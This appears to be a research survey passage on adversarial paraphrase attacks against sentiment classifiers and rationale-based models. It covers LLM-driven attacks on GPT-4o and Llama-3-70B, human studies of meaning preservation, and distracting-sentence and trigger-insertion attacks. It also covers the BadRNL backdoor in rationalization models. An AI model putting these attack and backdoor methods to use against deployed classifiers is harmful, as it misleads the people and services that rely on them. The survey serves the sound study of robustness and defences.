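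Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models as both attacker and victim. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, on five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An older method, which has a language model make preset changes such as typos, synonyms or undirected paraphrases, succeeded on at most about 1% of texts. Their own attacks, which give the rewriting model feedback after each attempt for up to eight rounds, succeeded on most texts even though the attacker received only labels.

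One version of their attack is close to paraphrasing guided by an explanation. A language model first explains in words why the victim model gave its label, and a second model turns that explanation into instructions for rewriting the text. A simpler version skips both steps and gives the rewriting model feedback only on whether its last attempt worked and stayed close enough to the original. Against GPT-4o, the average success rate across the five datasets was 67% with the explanation and 60% without it. Most of the difference came from one dataset of text messages, and the average difference on the other four was less than 3 points. Against Llama-3-70B, the averages were 82% and 80%.

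The comparison may understate how much the explanation and extra instructions help Llama. The simpler version did better on both spam datasets, but Sultana and colleagues noticed that many of its rewrites were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. The automatic similarity check, which also used Llama, had wrongly accepted them. But the explanation and extra instructions made the attack on GPT-4o nearly five times as expensive, at 7 cents per text instead of 1.5. The explanation was also a language model's account of the victim's reasons, which may sound convincing but be unfaithful. A rationale showing what the victim relied on might help more, but this experiment didn't include one.

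## Human judgements of whether the meaning survived

The main objection to this attack is that the marked words are usually the ones that express the opinion, so rewording them can change the opinion. The classifier may then be right to change its prediction. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of changing "good" to "tolerable", which leaves the sentence looking almost the same but may reverse its sentiment.

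The change can also be gradual. Here are four versions of one sentence, with invented figures:

| "The film is ..." | Readers who call it positive | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "an absolute delight" | 100% | 0.91 |
| "very enjoyable" | 98% | 0.47 |
| "pleasant enough" | 70% | 0.40 |
| "watchable" | 45% | 0.30 |

The classifier labels the last three negative, so an attacker who only counts flips would report three successes. "Very enjoyable" is a real success because almost every reader still takes it as praise. The "watchable" paraphrase fails because most readers no longer consider the sentence positive. Most readers still label "pleasant enough" positive, but it is much fainter praise than the original.

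Xu and colleagues labelled Yelp reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative, leaving out three-star reviews. If a paraphrase weakens five-star praise to three-star praise, it has no correct label under that rule.

Weaker praise can also change the sentiment of a mixed review. "The plot drags, but the two leads are an absolute delight" is positive overall. If "watchable" replaces "an absolute delight", the review is probably no longer positive, even though "watchable" is hardly a criticism. An attacker will tend to choose reviews like this, because the classifier's margin is small and one phrase contributes most of it.

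### Whether readers still see the same sentiment

Xu and colleagues say that an attack on a text classifier should produce text that fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads naturally and keeps the original's true label. They argue that software can estimate the first three, but only people can judge whether the true label has stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues tested three attacks on a recurrent network by showing crowdworkers 50 altered texts for each attack at each of two strengths. The workers judged the sentiment from the altered text alone and could answer "cannot tell". Xu and colleagues concluded that all three attacks "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment, especially on short Yelp reviews. But they also noticed that two of the attacks, including TextFooler, kept the sentiment more often at the greater strength. This doesn't fit their conclusion that attacks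 fool the classifier more often by giving up the original sentiment, though with samples this small it could be chance.

In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people assess more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, including the output of nine attacks that replace words. The texts came from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, and every altered text had fooled a DistilBERT classifier. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, without seeing the originals of the altered texts at this stage.

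People gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts. The attacks account for the remaining 17 percentage points or so.

The results vary widely between attacks:

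| Attack | Correct label | Thought computer-altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

TextFooler's result is the best evidence against the objection. It targets the most influential words, yet readers labelled its texts correctly almost as often as unaltered ones. The method of replacing words therefore seems to matter more than the choice of which words to replace. TextFooler looks for synonyms, whereas BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the gap. This can reverse the meaning, because "dreadful" fits most gaps where "delightful" does. Back-translation starts from the original phrase, which should help preserve the meaning, but in the test on film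 reviews described earlier only 68% of successful back-translations kept their label.

The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label, so a small edit does not guarantee that the sentiment survived.

One weakness of the study is that people had to choose between "positive" and "negative". BAE's 55% could mean that BAE reversed the sentiment of nearly half its texts, or that most of its texts were so unclear that people guessed.

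### Asking about meaning instead of sentiment

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum average. They thought earlier studies were wrong to ask about similarity, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words but mean different things.

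TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and texts from another synonym attack averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's checks stricter. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between a word and its replacement and to 0.98 between the two texts, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the attack on BERT now rarely worked:

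| Data | Success before | Success after | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 84% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 94% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 88% |

This doesn't mean that 84% to 94% of the earlier successes had changed the label. If readers label 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly, as they did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, counting only the texts that kept their label lowers its success rate on MR to only about 74%. Most of the remaining difference comes from texts that kept the sentiment but garbled the meaning, and from good rewrites that the strict checks rejected. Keeping the label may be enough for someone who only wants readers to come away with the same overall opinion, but an adversarial paraphrase has to meet the stricter standard.

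Some attacks do preserve the meaning. One that passed the strict checks only made "film" plural in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. No reader would change their label because of that. But "film" doesn't express the opinion, so the example doesn't show that an attacker can reword the words that do without changing the meaning.

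Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would perform on paraphrases that rigorously preserve meaning. Their thresholds wouldn't suit back-translation, because a good paraphrase of a whole phrase may score well below 0.98, and words can't be compared one by one when the number of words changes.

### Attacks designed to keep the label

In a later paper, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, tried to build label preservation into the attack. They trained a program to rewrite short Yelp reviews so that a recurrent network misclassified them, and added three safeguards one at a time. Each version lowered the network's accuracy to about the same level, 74% to 77%. Two annotators then judged a small sample from each:

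| Version | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Aim for a narrow flip | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Also keep opposites apart | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Also rewrite only influential words | 68% | 2% | 30% |

The program aims for a probability such as 0.6 for the wrong label, rather than 1.0, so that the prediction flips only narrowly. Reaching 1.0 tends to require text that really has the opposite sentiment. The next safeguard uses word representations that researchers have adjusted using dictionaries, so that opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" are no longer close together.

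The last safeguard is the most relevant here because it resembles an attack on a rationale. The program rewrites only the words to which the victim gives the most attention, typically words like "awesome" and "bad", and copies the rest of the review. If rewriting such words were especially likely to reverse the opinion, this step should have increased the share of reversed texts, but the share fell from 8% to 2%. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and the previous version could rewrite those words too. A version that rewrote only the *other* words would be a better comparison.

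### Whether readers notice the change

An attacker may also want a review that doesn't look tampered with. For *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The altered sentences came from four attacks on BERT, one of which introduces misspellings.

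Unaltered sentences had a mean score of 2.05, and altered ones 2.42. Two of the synonym attacks, including TextFooler at 2.24, had means that did not differ significantly from that of the unaltered sentences. BAE had the worst mean, 2.68. Raters often disagreed, and only 43 of the 315 sentences rated by three people got the same score from all three.

These readers seem much less suspicious than those in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts. Tonni and colleagues point out that the two results agree better if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, which gives 71%. But by that rule people were also suspicious of 61% of the unaltered sentences, compared with 21% in the earlier study. Counting only scores of 4 and 5 gives 17% for unaltered sentences, close to the earlier 21%, but 27% for altered ones, far below the earlier 60%. Neither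 cut-off therefore reconciles the two studies' results on how noticeable these attacks are.

Whether readers find a text suspicious is a poor measure of whether its sentiment survived, because a fluent review that means the opposite of the original doesn't look odd to someone who hasn't seen the original. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than TextFooler's but were far more likely to get the wrong label.

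### What automatic filters measure

Sentence similarity, the most common filter, is usually the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent the two texts, $u$ for the original and $v$ for the rewrite:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A simple case shows how this can miss a reversed opinion. Suppose a text's numbers are the average of its words' numbers, and all the words are equally long vectors at right angles to one another. Replacing one word in a text of $n$ words with an unrelated word then gives a similarity of

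$$\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Replacing one word with an unrelated word gives a similarity score of 0.95 for a 20-word sentence and 0.995 for a 215-word review. Any single replacement in a text of more than 50 words would pass even the strict threshold of 0.98. Replacing a word with its opposite would usually score higher than replacing it with an unrelated word, because the opposite's vector is closer to the original word's.

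Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated, but the results of Morris and colleagues suggest a similar problem. When they dropped the check on individual words and kept the 0.98 threshold for whole texts, the attack's success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% on MR sentences and from 13.9% to 87.1% on full-length IMDB reviews. The whole-text check evidently did little to limit the attack on long texts.

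Similarity scores are more useful for comparing whole attacks. Xu and colleagues found in 2020 that scores from a sentence encoder generally matched people's judgements of how well each attack paraphrased. Counting shared words was less reliable.

Entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, can be better at catching paraphrases that weaken an opinion if the filter checks both directions. "The film is watchable" follows from "the film is an absolute delight", but the reverse isn't true, so a two-way check should reject the rewrite. A one-way check from the original would accept it because a delightful film is also watchable. So would a filter that only looks for contradictions, like the one in the trained paraphraser described earlier. But a two-way check may also reject good paraphrases, since "very enjoyable" doesn't strictly imply "an absolute delight". An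 entailment model is also a classifier, so unusual wording may fool both it and the sentiment classifier.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ words, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of each word given those before it. Low perplexity suggests fluent text, but the formula doesn't include the original, so it can't detect a change in meaning. Other fluency checks have their own problems. Xu and colleagues tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English, and it approved of strings of nearly random words. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a grammar checker found errors in 18% of the altered texts, while people thought the attacks had introduced errors into 41%.

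Translation-quality scores can also be high when a text has lost some of its emotion. Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, used three small language models to back-translate Reddit comments through five languages. The results scored 0.86 to 0.87 on COMET, a measure of translation quality, which they consider high. But classifiers trained to recognise 22 emotions scored 2.9 to 4.9 points lower on the back-translations in F1, a measure of accuracy. Asking the models to preserve emotion and tone made little difference.

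Wiśniewski and Czudy attribute the loss to the translations, but the classifiers may also have contributed. On the same translations by the best model, ModernBERT lost 3.0 points and BERT lost 3.8, which suggests that some of BERT's loss came from handling new wordings poorly. As with the attack, when a classifier changes its answer after back-translation, that change alone can't show whether the text's meaning changed or the classifier made a mistake.

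### Counterfactual editing

Like this attack, counterfactual editors find the words that influenced a prediction and replace them, but they try to produce a text that deserves the opposite label.

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) starts with the rationale of a select-then-predict model. It blanks out the words in the rationale and has the language model T5 fill the gaps, with the opposite label as an instruction. An edit is valid if the text's true label has changed, which would count as a failure for an adversarial paraphrase.

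Treviso and colleagues used a separate classifier to estimate validity on IMDB. It gave the intended new label to 76% of CREST's edits when CREST could blank out up to 30% of the words, and to 93% when the limit was 50%. Human counterfactual edits also scored 93%. So replacing the words in a rationale is often enough to reverse a review's sentiment if the replacements are meant to do so. The same classifier gave the opposite label to 28% of the texts from PWWS, which was only meant to swap in synonyms. Some of those texts may have changed sentiment, and the classifier may have mislabelled others. Two people also rated the validity of 50 IMDB texts. They rated human edits above CREST's, and CREST's above those of an earlier program, MiCE.

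*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) introduces MiCE, which uses the classifier's gradients to pick words to blank out. It searches for the smallest share of the text it needs to replace and stops as soon as the prediction flips. On 5,000 IMDB reviews, it flipped every prediction, with edits averaging 17% of a review's length. Choosing the blanks at random while training the program that fills them raised the average to 26%.

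MiCE only checks the classifier's prediction, so it sometimes produces something close to an adversarial example. In one enthusiastic review, it changed just the score at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to negative although the rest of the text was full of praise. This shows that the words a classifier depends on can differ from those that express most of the opinion. The edit isn't a paraphrase, though, because the score is part of the meaning.

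Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with edits people made to change the true label of 76 reviews. MiCE changed 30% of the words that people changed. Its edits amounted to 18% of a review's length, so picking words at random would have matched no more than about 18% of them. The words that matter to the classifier therefore overlap only partly with those people would change to reverse the opinion. This weakens the objection somewhat, although there may be several equally good ways to reverse a review.

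### How to test the objection

A sound test would back-translate the rationale in one set of reviews and random spans of the same length in another, then ask people to judge the sentiment of the originals and the rewrites. No rater should see two versions of the same review or know what the classifier predicted. Each text needs several raters, given how much people disagree, and raters should be able to answer "cannot tell". Asking for a star rating would also show where praise has weakened without turning negative.

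The raters should also see some rewrites that didn't change the prediction. If the classifier is mostly responding to real changes in sentiment, the raters' sentiment labels should change much more often for the rewrites that changed its prediction than for the others.

The samples need to be fairly large. If 70% of 50 rewrites keep their label, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for 400 rewrites.

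With invented numbers, the main comparison might look like this:

| Back-translated words | Predictions flipped | Flips that kept the label | Valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Random spans | 15% | 87% | 13% |

Targeting the rationale seems to add 25 percentage points to the success rate before anyone checks the labels, but it adds 11 after they are checked. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from rewrites that had changed the opinion or made it unclear.

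## Attacks on models that predict from their own rationales

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and picks the words that form the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The rationale is therefore the predictor's entire input, whereas an ordinary classifier's rationale is an estimate of which words mattered. But the rationale doesn't show why the selector picked those words. An attacker can fool the model through either the selector or the predictor.

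### Two ways a paraphrase can succeed

Write $R(x)$ for the mask that the selector outputs for a text $x$. The prediction is then

$$C(R(x) \odot x).$$

The text appears twice in this formula, so a paraphrase $x'$ can affect the prediction in two ways. The selector may still pick the reworded phrase, and the predictor may misclassify it. Or the selector may stop picking the phrase, so the predictor receives different words, which it may classify correctly.

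To separate the two effects, take the original mask and carry it over to the paraphrase, so that it marks the new wording of whatever the selector picked before. Call this mask $\tilde m$. If $p$ is the predictor's probability for the correct label, the total drop is

$$\underbrace{p(R(x) \odot x) - p(\tilde m \odot x')}_{\text{new wording}} + \underbrace{p(\tilde m \odot x') - p(R(x') \odot x')}_{\text{new selection}}.$$

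Take the invented review again, "The plot drags, but the two leads are an absolute delight to watch". Suppose the selector picks the last five words and the predictor is linear, with the same log-odds as before: 2.80 for the phrase, −0.63 for "the plot drags" and a starting value of 0.14. The original rationale then gets a probability of 0.95 for positive. The attacker changes the phrase to "simply a treat to look at", which contributes 0.25. The result depends on what the selector picks next:

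| Words the selector picks | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "simply a treat to look at" | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Both phrases | −0.24 | 0.44 |
| "the plot drags" | −0.49 | 0.38 |

This paraphrase flipped the ordinary classifier because the complaint about the plot always contributed to the score. Here the complaint contributes only if the selector picks it. If the selector keeps only the reworded phrase, the label stays positive. Even a completely neutral paraphrase would leave the log-odds at the starting value of 0.14, which is just positive. To flip the label through the predictor alone, the attacker needs praise that the predictor scores as negative, which is harder to find than praise it scores near zero.

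The attack is easier when the paraphrase also changes which words the model selects, because a mixed review already contains real criticism that can be selected. In the last row, the probability falls by 0.57, of which 0.35 comes from the new wording and 0.22 from the new selection. Some selectors keep a fixed share of the words, so when one phrase drops out, other words must replace it.

The faithfulness measures also work differently for these models. Sufficiency is zero by construction when the attacker feeds the rationale straight to the predictor, so it gives no information. Comprehensiveness is more useful because deleting the rationale and rerunning the whole model makes the selector pick from the remaining words. The new prediction shows roughly what would happen if the selector left a paraphrase out of the rationale.

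If a service returns a new rationale with every prediction, an attacker can use it to infer why a paraphrase changed the label. If the rationale still covers the reworded phrase, the new wording probably caused the change. If the selector now picks different text, that selection is at least partly the cause. An attacker could also collect many rationales with their labels and train a surrogate predictor on them, since each pair is a complete example of the predictor's input and output.

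### Adding distracting sentences

Most tests of these models add text instead of rewording it. Chen and colleagues attacked two select-then-predict models built on BERT, VIB and SPECTRA, and compared them with a BERT model that receives the full text. VIB scores each word or sentence and keeps a fixed share with the highest scores. SPECTRA chooses which to keep by solving an optimisation problem with a length limit.

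The experiments used reviews of beer (for appearance) and hotels (for cleanliness), and three tasks that involve a passage of text: checking a claim (FEVER), judging a proposed answer to a question (MultiRC) and finding the answer (SQuAD). Adding random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered the models' scores by only a point or two. The stronger attack added a distracting sentence, which expressed the opposite opinion about something irrelevant in the reviews and resembled the claim or question in the other tasks. For example, when the question was where Super Bowl 50 took place, the added sentence was "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago."

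These are the scores before and after that attack, averaged over adding the sentence at the start and at the end. They are accuracy, except on SQuAD, where they measure overlap with the correct answer:

| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
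| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that select-then-predict models are generally more robust on every task except Hotel, because their scores fall less under attack. But on the passage tasks, these models score lower before the attack. Under attack, the full-text model still beats both VIB and SPECTRA on SQuAD and beats SPECTRA on FEVER. The clear gains are for both select-then-predict models on Beer and for VIB on FEVER.

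Results on the two review tasks differ because of the words in the added sentence. On Beer, VIB picked "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time, so the predictor rarely received them. On Hotel, where the task is to judge cleanliness, VIB picked "dirty" or "clean" from a sentence such as "My car is dirty" 98.5% of the time. It picked "old" or "new" half the time. The selector had evidently learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

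On the Hotel dataset, VIB selected only 18% of the added text, but its accuracy fell by 35 points. The share of attack text that the model selects is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

The position of the distracting sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned where in a passage the answer usually is. A paraphrase that moves a phrase might therefore change whether the selector picks it, even if the wording stays much the same.

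Training the selector on human rationales, the passages that people had marked, improved the model on normal text, but the improvement disappeared under attack. The selector became more likely to pick the right passage, but also more likely to pick the distracting sentence added by the attack. On MultiRC, VIB picked that sentence 36% of the time without human rationales and 59% with them. Human rationales hardly changed the scores under attack, which were 63.6 and 63.7 on MultiRC and 56.5 in both cases on SQuAD.

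The predictor can sometimes resist an attack even when the selector picks the attack text. On FEVER, with the distracting sentence at the start, VIB was right 91% of the time when it picked only the correct evidence, 83% when it also picked the attack, and 74% when it picked only the attack. To make VIB leave out the attack more often, Chen and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences to the training passages and penalised the selector for picking them. This raised the share of cases in which VIB picked only the correct evidence from 32% to 65%, and its accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%.

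Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, went further and trained the selector on the attack itself. They added a distracting sentence to a copy of each training example and labelled every word as part of the attack or not. Averaged over MultiRC, FEVER and SQuAD, and over BERT and RoBERTa, the resulting models scored 10.4 points higher under attack than unprotected full-text models. Most of that gain did not require a selector, since full-text models trained on the same altered examples, without the word labels, scored within 2.4 points of the models with one.

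On MultiRC and FEVER, the selector let through at most 6% of the attack words. On SQuAD, where people had rewritten the distracting sentences to sound natural, it let through 28% with BERT and 16% with RoBERTa. This is still a good result, since the only attacks in its training data were computer-written, but the headline figure of over 90% ignored doesn't apply to these more natural attacks.

The selector also kept 96% to 99% of the ordinary text. It had become a filter for one kind of attack. A rationale that contains almost the whole passage explains very little and would presumably be of little help to an attacker.

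Zhang and colleagues got shorter rationales by also training on human ones, which cut the share of ordinary text to between 14% and 24%. The effect on accuracy was mixed, partly because short rationales can leave out something essential. In one example, the question was how many thank-you cards Susan sent. The selector left out both the attack and the sentence with the number of friends at her party, so the predictor gave the wrong answer.

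That mistake resembles a paraphrase that drops out of the rationale, since in both cases the predictor is missing words it needs. It also shows why results for added text are weak evidence about paraphrases. The selector should leave out a sentence that an attacker adds, but if the attacker rewords the rationale, the new words express the opinion, and leaving them out is one way for the attack to succeed. A selector trained to avoid odd wording could therefore make paraphrase attacks easier. Chen and colleagues left out attacks that edit existing text, partly because a selector can only ignore words, so the predictor still has to understand any edited passage that the selector correctly picks. Zhang and colleagues note that adapting their method to attacks that remove or change words would take considerable work.

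### How edits change the rationale

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing paraphrases in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. They replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives in film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each replacement had to be both one of 30 words BERT generated for that position and a WordNet synonym of the original word. One swap changed "piece" to "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". Five graduate students checked 20 swaps each and judged that 91 of the 100 kept the sentiment. They also judged that the original rationale would still be adequate for all 91.

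Zheng and colleagues applied the swaps to two select-then-predict models, though not in an attempt to fool them. One was Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's design, and the other was a later version that gives each word a weight between 0 and 1. Each model selected about a quarter of the words and assigned one of five labels, from very negative to very positive. The first labeled 43% of the sentences correctly, and the second 47%.

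When a word swap left the prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed 23% of the time in the older design and 34% in the newer one. Most of these changes added or dropped a single word. In the older design, 78% of the changes were at the swapped word, compared with only 30% in the newer one, where the rest were often five or more words away. An attacker who rewords one phrase may therefore change whether the selector picks another phrase.

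A paraphrase can drop out of the rationale only if the selector responds to harmless edits, and these figures show that selectors do. They don't show how often this changes the label, because Zheng and colleagues excluded the swaps that did. The share of sentences with each predicted label moved by at most five percentage points, but more predictions than that could have flipped, since flips in opposite directions cancel out.

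Adjectives and adverbs were more stable than nouns and verbs. In the older design, adjectives made up 31% of the words in rationales but only 21% of the changes. This is somewhat discouraging for an attacker, because adjectives express much of the sentiment. The result for adverbs, 13% of the words and 2% of the changes, is weaker evidence of stability, because the swaps never replaced an adverb and most changes in this design were at the swapped word.

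In a study by Zheng and colleagues, people could not predict the changes. Graduate students with machine-learning experience saw ten examples of a model's selections, then had to choose between a real selection and a false one. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give 40. An attacker who wants to change the selection will probably have to test paraphrases on the model.

With access to the model's weights, an attacker can search more efficiently. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, built a program called UAT2E that changes the rationale while keeping the prediction. It looks for a set of words to insert that maximises

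$$D_z(z', z) - \beta\, D_y(\hat y', \hat y),$$

where $D_z$ measures the change in the rationale, $D_y$ the change in the prediction, and $\beta$ how heavily to penalise the latter. The program uses gradients to find promising replacements for each inserted word, tries the 15 nearest, and keeps the best. It inserts the same 25 words into every text in a dataset, in five groups of five. One group was "yet coincidentally first as given".

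On beer reviews, it had almost the opposite effect on SPECTRA from the sentences of Chen and colleagues:

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Agreement with human rationales | Inserted words picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT2E | 91.7% → 91.1% | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51% |
| Distracting sentence | 91.1% → 76.9% | 38.3 → 37.0 | 15% |

Agreement between the model's rationales and human ones is scored from 0 to 100. The distracting sentence changed many predictions but barely affected agreement, whereas UAT2E affected agreement much more but changed few predictions. Checking only for obviously bad rationales will therefore miss some attacks that change predictions.

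UAT2E only partly changed the rationale, and it changed the useful words least. The selections before and after the attack overlapped by 83% among the words that people had marked, compared with 58% over the whole text. The predictor kept receiving most of the useful words along with many meaningless ones, so it isn't surprising that its predictions held.

Neither using BERT instead of a simpler network nor training on human rationales protected the rationales. Adversarial training meant to protect the predictions didn't help much, and it made one model's rationales easier to attack. Insertions found on one model also worked on others, though somewhat less well, so an attacker could find them using a surrogate model.

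A paraphrase of a review would not contain 25 words of nonsense, but the same kind of search could in principle look for paraphrases that push a phrase out of the rationale. Reversing the sign of the second term would make the search reward a change of label. Zhang, Kong and colleagues did not try this, and paraphrasing leaves far fewer choices than free insertion does.

### Cues that only the two parts share

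So far, the rationale has shown which words the predictor used, even if it was unclear why the selector chose them. But because the selector and predictor are trained together, they can learn to rely on cues that have little to do with the words' meaning.

Zheng and colleagues describe a version that would be hard to spot, in which the selector contains a hidden classifier that uses the whole text. If this classifier predicts "positive", the selector picks the three most positive words, and if it predicts "negative", the three most negative. The predictor then outputs the same label. Every rationale would look sensible, even though the hidden classifier had determined the label before the selector picked any words.

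If an attacker reworded "delight", the selector in such a model might just pick the next most positive word. The attacker would have to fool the hidden classifier, which could depend on words that never appear in the rationale. If that worked, the new rationale would contain "drags" and look as reasonable as the old one. This is an argument about what training could produce, and Zheng and colleagues don't show that their models worked this way. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, masks without words partly predicted the label, which suggests that selectors do pass on some information of this kind.

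The cue can also be an accident. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how a selector can create a false correlation in a dataset that has none. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so a full stop tells the reader nothing about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a full stop from 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones. For the predictor, which receives only what the selector picked, a full stop now means an 80% chance of "positive". If $T$ is the full stop, $Y$ the label, $Z$ the rationale and $g$ the selector, then

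$$P(Y = 1 \mid T) = 0.5 \quad \text{but} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid Z = T, g) = 0.8.$$

Once the predictor learns to associate full stops with positive labels, training rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens the false cue. Liu and colleagues give a real example, which they acknowledge is cherry-picked. A standard model's selector picked a single full stop from a beer review labelled positive for appearance, and the predictor got the label right.

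One experiment tested how readily predictors learn false cues by having a selector pick 10% of each beer review more or less at random, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews. A selector that never receives the labels can't build up a systematic cue, so this predictor may largely have memorised its training examples. The experiment shows that high training accuracy doesn't prove a rationale is meaningful, but it is weaker evidence that selectors usually create false cues.

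Liu and colleagues expose these cues with a second selector, $A$, trained to make the predictor wrong. It doesn't alter the review and only changes which words the predictor receives:

$$C(A(x) \odot x).$$

If the predictor treats full stops as positive, $A$ can pick a full stop from a negative review and get the prediction "positive". $A$ has less to work with when the predictor relies on real praise, because most negative reviews contain little of it. The attack succeeded very often on standard models trained on beer reviews, which suggests that their predictors had learned some false cues. However, $A$ can also succeed by picking genuine praise from a mixed review labelled negative, so a successful attack doesn't always reveal a false cue.

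The remedy is to train the predictor to give each label a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives words picked by $A$. The attack's success rate then fell to around 50%, about what guessing would give. Adding the remedy to the standard model also made its rationales agree better with human ones in all nine tests on beer reviews. The largest improvement was in a test on appearance, where agreement rose from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%.

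A reviewer can't run this attack on a real service, because the service's own selector chooses the words. But rationales that look absurd to a user may be the most useful to an attacker, because false cues could make paraphrasing much easier. If the displayed rationale is a full stop, for example, the attacker can replace it with a semicolon or an exclamation mark without changing the opinion, although the selector may then pick another full stop.

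The remedy could also have a drawback. In the mathematical analysis by Liu and colleagues, a kind of praise appears in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and $P_2$ of negative ones. The selector picks it from the positive reviews and $A$ picks it from the negative ones. The predictor's probability of "positive" for that praise settles at

$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}.$$

If the praise appears in 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.875, or log-odds of 1.95. In the worst case, where the praise is equally common in both, the probability is 0.75, so the predictor still gets the label right. Without the remedy, the probability in this simplified setting would approach 1. The remedy removes the easier trick with punctuation, but the smaller margin might make it easier to flip the label by rewording genuine praise.

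Someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen label whenever a text contains a particular trigger. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Rationalization*, found that standard backdoor methods work poorly on select-then-predict models because the selector often leaves the trigger out of the rationale. Their method, BadRNL, therefore trains the selector to include the trigger and the predictor to associate it with the chosen label.

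Without defences, BadRNL succeeded on 100% of texts with the trigger on both FEVER and MultiRC, while two existing methods succeeded on 47% to 62% on FEVER. The improvement was smaller on MultiRC because the triggers produced the chosen label 64% to 75% of the time even in models without a backdoor. The backdoor was also hard to notice in normal use. On FEVER, with sentence-long triggers, accuracy on clean text was 70.3%, against 69.7% without the backdoor, and the rationales matched human ones about equally well. A paraphrase can succeed by affecting either the selector or the predictor, but a backdoor needs the selector to pick the trigger and the predictor to respond to it. The attacker also has to control the training, so the attack mainly threatens people who download a model someone else trained.

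## Tests of defences, including withholding the explanation

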